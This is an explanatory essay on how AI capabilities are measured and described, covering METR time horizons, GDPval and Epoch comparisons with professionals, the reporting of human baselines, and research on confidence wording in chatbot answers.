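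A 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks is an average, and the chance on an individual task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would have produced six identical results. Knowing which third a task belongs to would help a user a lot, but the horizon doesn't provide that information.

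### A horizon of about a week

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Cotra (2026), who works there, describes the problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimates had also become sensitive to choices in the analysis. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had.

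*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports METR's main findings that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

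Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten in a year. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months, which multiplies it by a little over three, though they thought progress might have sped up since 2024. (The news site Newsroom America, in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), gives the original finding as four months.) Kwa and colleagues put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes in spring 2025, and at the slower pace the horizon would have reached only about 12 hours by November 2026. People who follow these measurements professionally have lately expected too little progress. Cotra's median forecast in January was 24 hours by the end of the year, and she gave only about a one-in-five chance to more than 40.

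The week-long figure is rough, because most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and calculated that a systematic error in human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours, or from two working days to more than two weeks. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any one model's horizon. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

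The same multiple on METR's scale can also represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

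METR also added tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful enough to adopt. Claude Opus 5.5 did best and was rated "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There were only a few such tasks, and METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that they are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The results are little evidence of how fast models will improve at them.

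### "A week's worth of work"

Faisal's headline makes a time horizon sound almost like a job description. A reader told that AI can finish a week's worth of human work might picture an employee who starts on Monday and finishes everything by Friday. The article is more careful, but the headline leaves out the failure rate and the kind of work.

A horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the system runs. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a system with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task within a few hours. Describing that horizon as "a day's work" therefore understates the system's speed.

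A day's work is also rarely a single eight-hour task. METR counts work as a single task only if it can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks. Suppose an office worker's day consists of 16 unrelated half-hour jobs, and a system has a 50% horizon of eight hours and a success rate that falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's. It would succeed at each job about 90% of the time and finish 14 or 15 of them on an average day. If failures are independent, it would finish all 16 on about one day in five. The same system would fail half of the tasks that take a person the whole day, so a manager needs to know whether she is delegating one long task or many short ones.

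The time horizon also depends on which humans are timed. METR's contractors start without knowing the project, so METR compares them to "a new hire or freelance contractor". Someone who has worked on the same code for years might need 40 minutes for a task that takes a newcomer two hours, and timing that person instead would cut the horizon by two thirds even though the AI system hadn't changed. METR adds that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that software can't score. AI agents did worse on messier tasks in the original study, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR scored it holistically instead of automatically.

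The drop may be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026), an author and investor, compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He concludes that at 80% success the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Faisal, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google.

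Those ratios are uncertain, because Naam inferred the longer horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. The horizons on the companies' internal tasks would also be too short if some of those tasks were impossible, an objection Naam addresses. But OpenAI agrees about the direction of the difference. It reported that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. METR had also warned that horizons across all economically valuable work would range over several orders of magnitude, and a 33-fold difference is only about one and a half orders of magnitude. Naam's figures are therefore a better argument against reading the chart as a measure of work in general than against the chart itself.

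### Comparing finished work with a professional's

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, evaluates finished work. Its tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. In October 2025, the best models' work was approaching that of these experts in quality.

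"Approaching an experienced practitioner of the same occupation" is much more specific than "PhD-level", because readers know who the human is and what the two produced. But it covers only the deliverable. An architect's job includes finding out what the client can afford, and the drawings can be excellent even if the architect has misunderstood this. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did better with more reasoning effort, more context about the task and better supporting software, so a customer who supplies less context can expect worse results. OpenAI ran this comparison on its own industry's products, but it released 220 of the tasks and an automated grading service, so outsiders can test newer models.

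A year later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six much stronger models on tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of capabilities.

Epoch tested models on its own work and applied a pass mark, whereas OpenAI compared quality across dozens of occupations, so Epoch's result doesn't mean that models have got worse since GDPval. A pass mark leaves out much of the information a buyer needs. A model that does nine tasks out of ten to an employee's standard and one that does only one could both fail, but only the second would be useless to most employers.

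### Who the humans were

A comparison with people depends on which people took the test and under what conditions, but researchers often omit this information. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 benchmark reports from a widely used toolkit for testing models that interpret images. Only 49 included a human baseline, meaning a score from people on the same test. Of those, 47 gave a number, but only one stated a time limit and only one gave the screen resolution. Without these details, readers can't tell whether "better than humans" means better than people who had ten seconds or an hour to look at each picture, or whether those people used a phone.

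*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, sets out what a developer should disclose:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them
- how well they did, with a reason if the statistic differs from the one used for the model
- what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's
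- if nobody took the test, why a human comparison was unsuitable or impractical, and what the developer used as a reference point in its place.

Pay and time limits belong on such a list too, because a well-paid specialist will try harder than a volunteer in a hurry. OpenAI's claim that o1 exceeded experts with PhDs would not have met the standard, since the announcement gave the experts' qualifications but not their number. METR does better by describing its contractors' experience, instructions and tools, and by acknowledging that their times are probably longer than those of an expert doing similar work in a regular job.

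Full disclosure lets readers see what is wrong with a comparison, but it doesn't make the comparison fair. Most people will never read these details, so they are mainly useful to journalists and rival researchers who want to check a headline.

### How sure the system is of one answer

Horizons and success rates describe a system's record, but people also want to know whether to doubt a particular answer. In experiments summarized by UC Irvine (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's wording could help people decide. They recruited 301 people in the United States and gave each 40 questions, from high school to professional level, with answers from a language model. Participants judged how likely each answer was to be correct.

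People consistently overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its ordinary answers and explanations. Steyvers compares people's beliefs about the model's accuracy with the model's own confidence, as well as with its score. He calls the difference between those beliefs and the model's confidence the calibration gap. He also describes a discrimination gap, which is the difference between how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones.

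The researchers then changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence. An answer could begin "I am not sure the answer is A", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely, their estimates of accuracy improved, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also trusted longer explanations more, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate, so a company could raise trust by making its chatbot wordier.

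An example shows what this kind of statement can do that a title can't. Suppose a system gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones:

| Wording | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I am sure" | 57 | 3 |
| "I am somewhat sure" | 18 | 7 |
| "I am not sure" | 5 | 10 |

A user with time to check 15 answers would find three mistakes on average by choosing at random, but ten by checking the 15 that the system marked as uncertain. Her over-reliance falls from 85% to 50% with the same effort. The benefit disappears if the system expresses as much confidence in its mistakes as in its correct answers. The three errors stated with confidence will also be harder to catch, because she has a reason not to check them.

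The Irvine participants only gave probabilities and never had to accept, check or act on an answer, so the experiments are good evidence about trust but weaker evidence about reliance.

Evidence from other experiments is mixed. When people divided mathematics questions between a person and an AI system, many still missed the best split after seeing the results of their practice choices. All participants saw these results, so the study can't show how much they helped. In the Delft experiment on health advice, some people trusted an assistant more because of links they never opened. Users might similarly take a confidence statement as a sign that the system is honest and a reason to be less careful.

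### Which description to use

The formats differ in whether they name the task, whether they give a failure rate, and whether someone without training can use them.

| Description | Names the task? | Gives a failure rate? | Usable by a lay reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title, such as "PhD-level" | Rarely | No | Easily, but for much more than the evidence covers |
| Time horizon | Only in the fine print | Yes, 50% or 20% | With difficulty, since it sounds like running time |
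| Success rate by type of task | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the reader's task is on the list |
| Comparison with a professional's work | Yes, by occupation | Not necessarily | Yes, for a familiar occupation |
| Confidence statement | Yes, one answer | Only if testers have checked the wording against results | Yes |

A success rate by type of task is the best of these replacements for someone whose task is on the list. A manager could have used OpenAI's separate figures for monitoring training runs and writing serving code to decide where to spend her time. But lists are never complete, so someone with a new task has to guess which listed task it resembles. Confidence statements help people judge answers a system has already given, but not decide whether to buy the system.

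There is also a good case for keeping human comparisons in a shorter, stricter form, because most people know roughly what a two-hour job is. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* describes human time as a common measure for very different tasks, and Cotra considers it the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive. METR's "new hire or freelance contractor" is itself a comparison with a job, and it helps because it specifies that the person doesn't know the project.

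A scoped comparison states the model, the task, the person and the success rate. One for GPT-5 could be "In August 2025, GPT-5 completed about half of the self-contained software tasks that take a skilled newcomer two hours." This is longer than "a PhD-level expert in any topic", but ordinary readers can understand it and programmers can dispute it.

A task-specific claim may lose its limits when people repeat it. Some retellings of Mira Murati's forecast dropped "for specific tasks", and Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review found people often misinterpreted METR's chart too. Companies can at least choose wording that misleads less when shortened. "PhD-level on some science questions" becomes "PhD-level", which has no limit on subject or task. "Fails half of two-hour coding tasks" might become "fails half of coding tasks", which is wrong and understates the system's ability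 on short tasks, but still gives people a reason to check its work.
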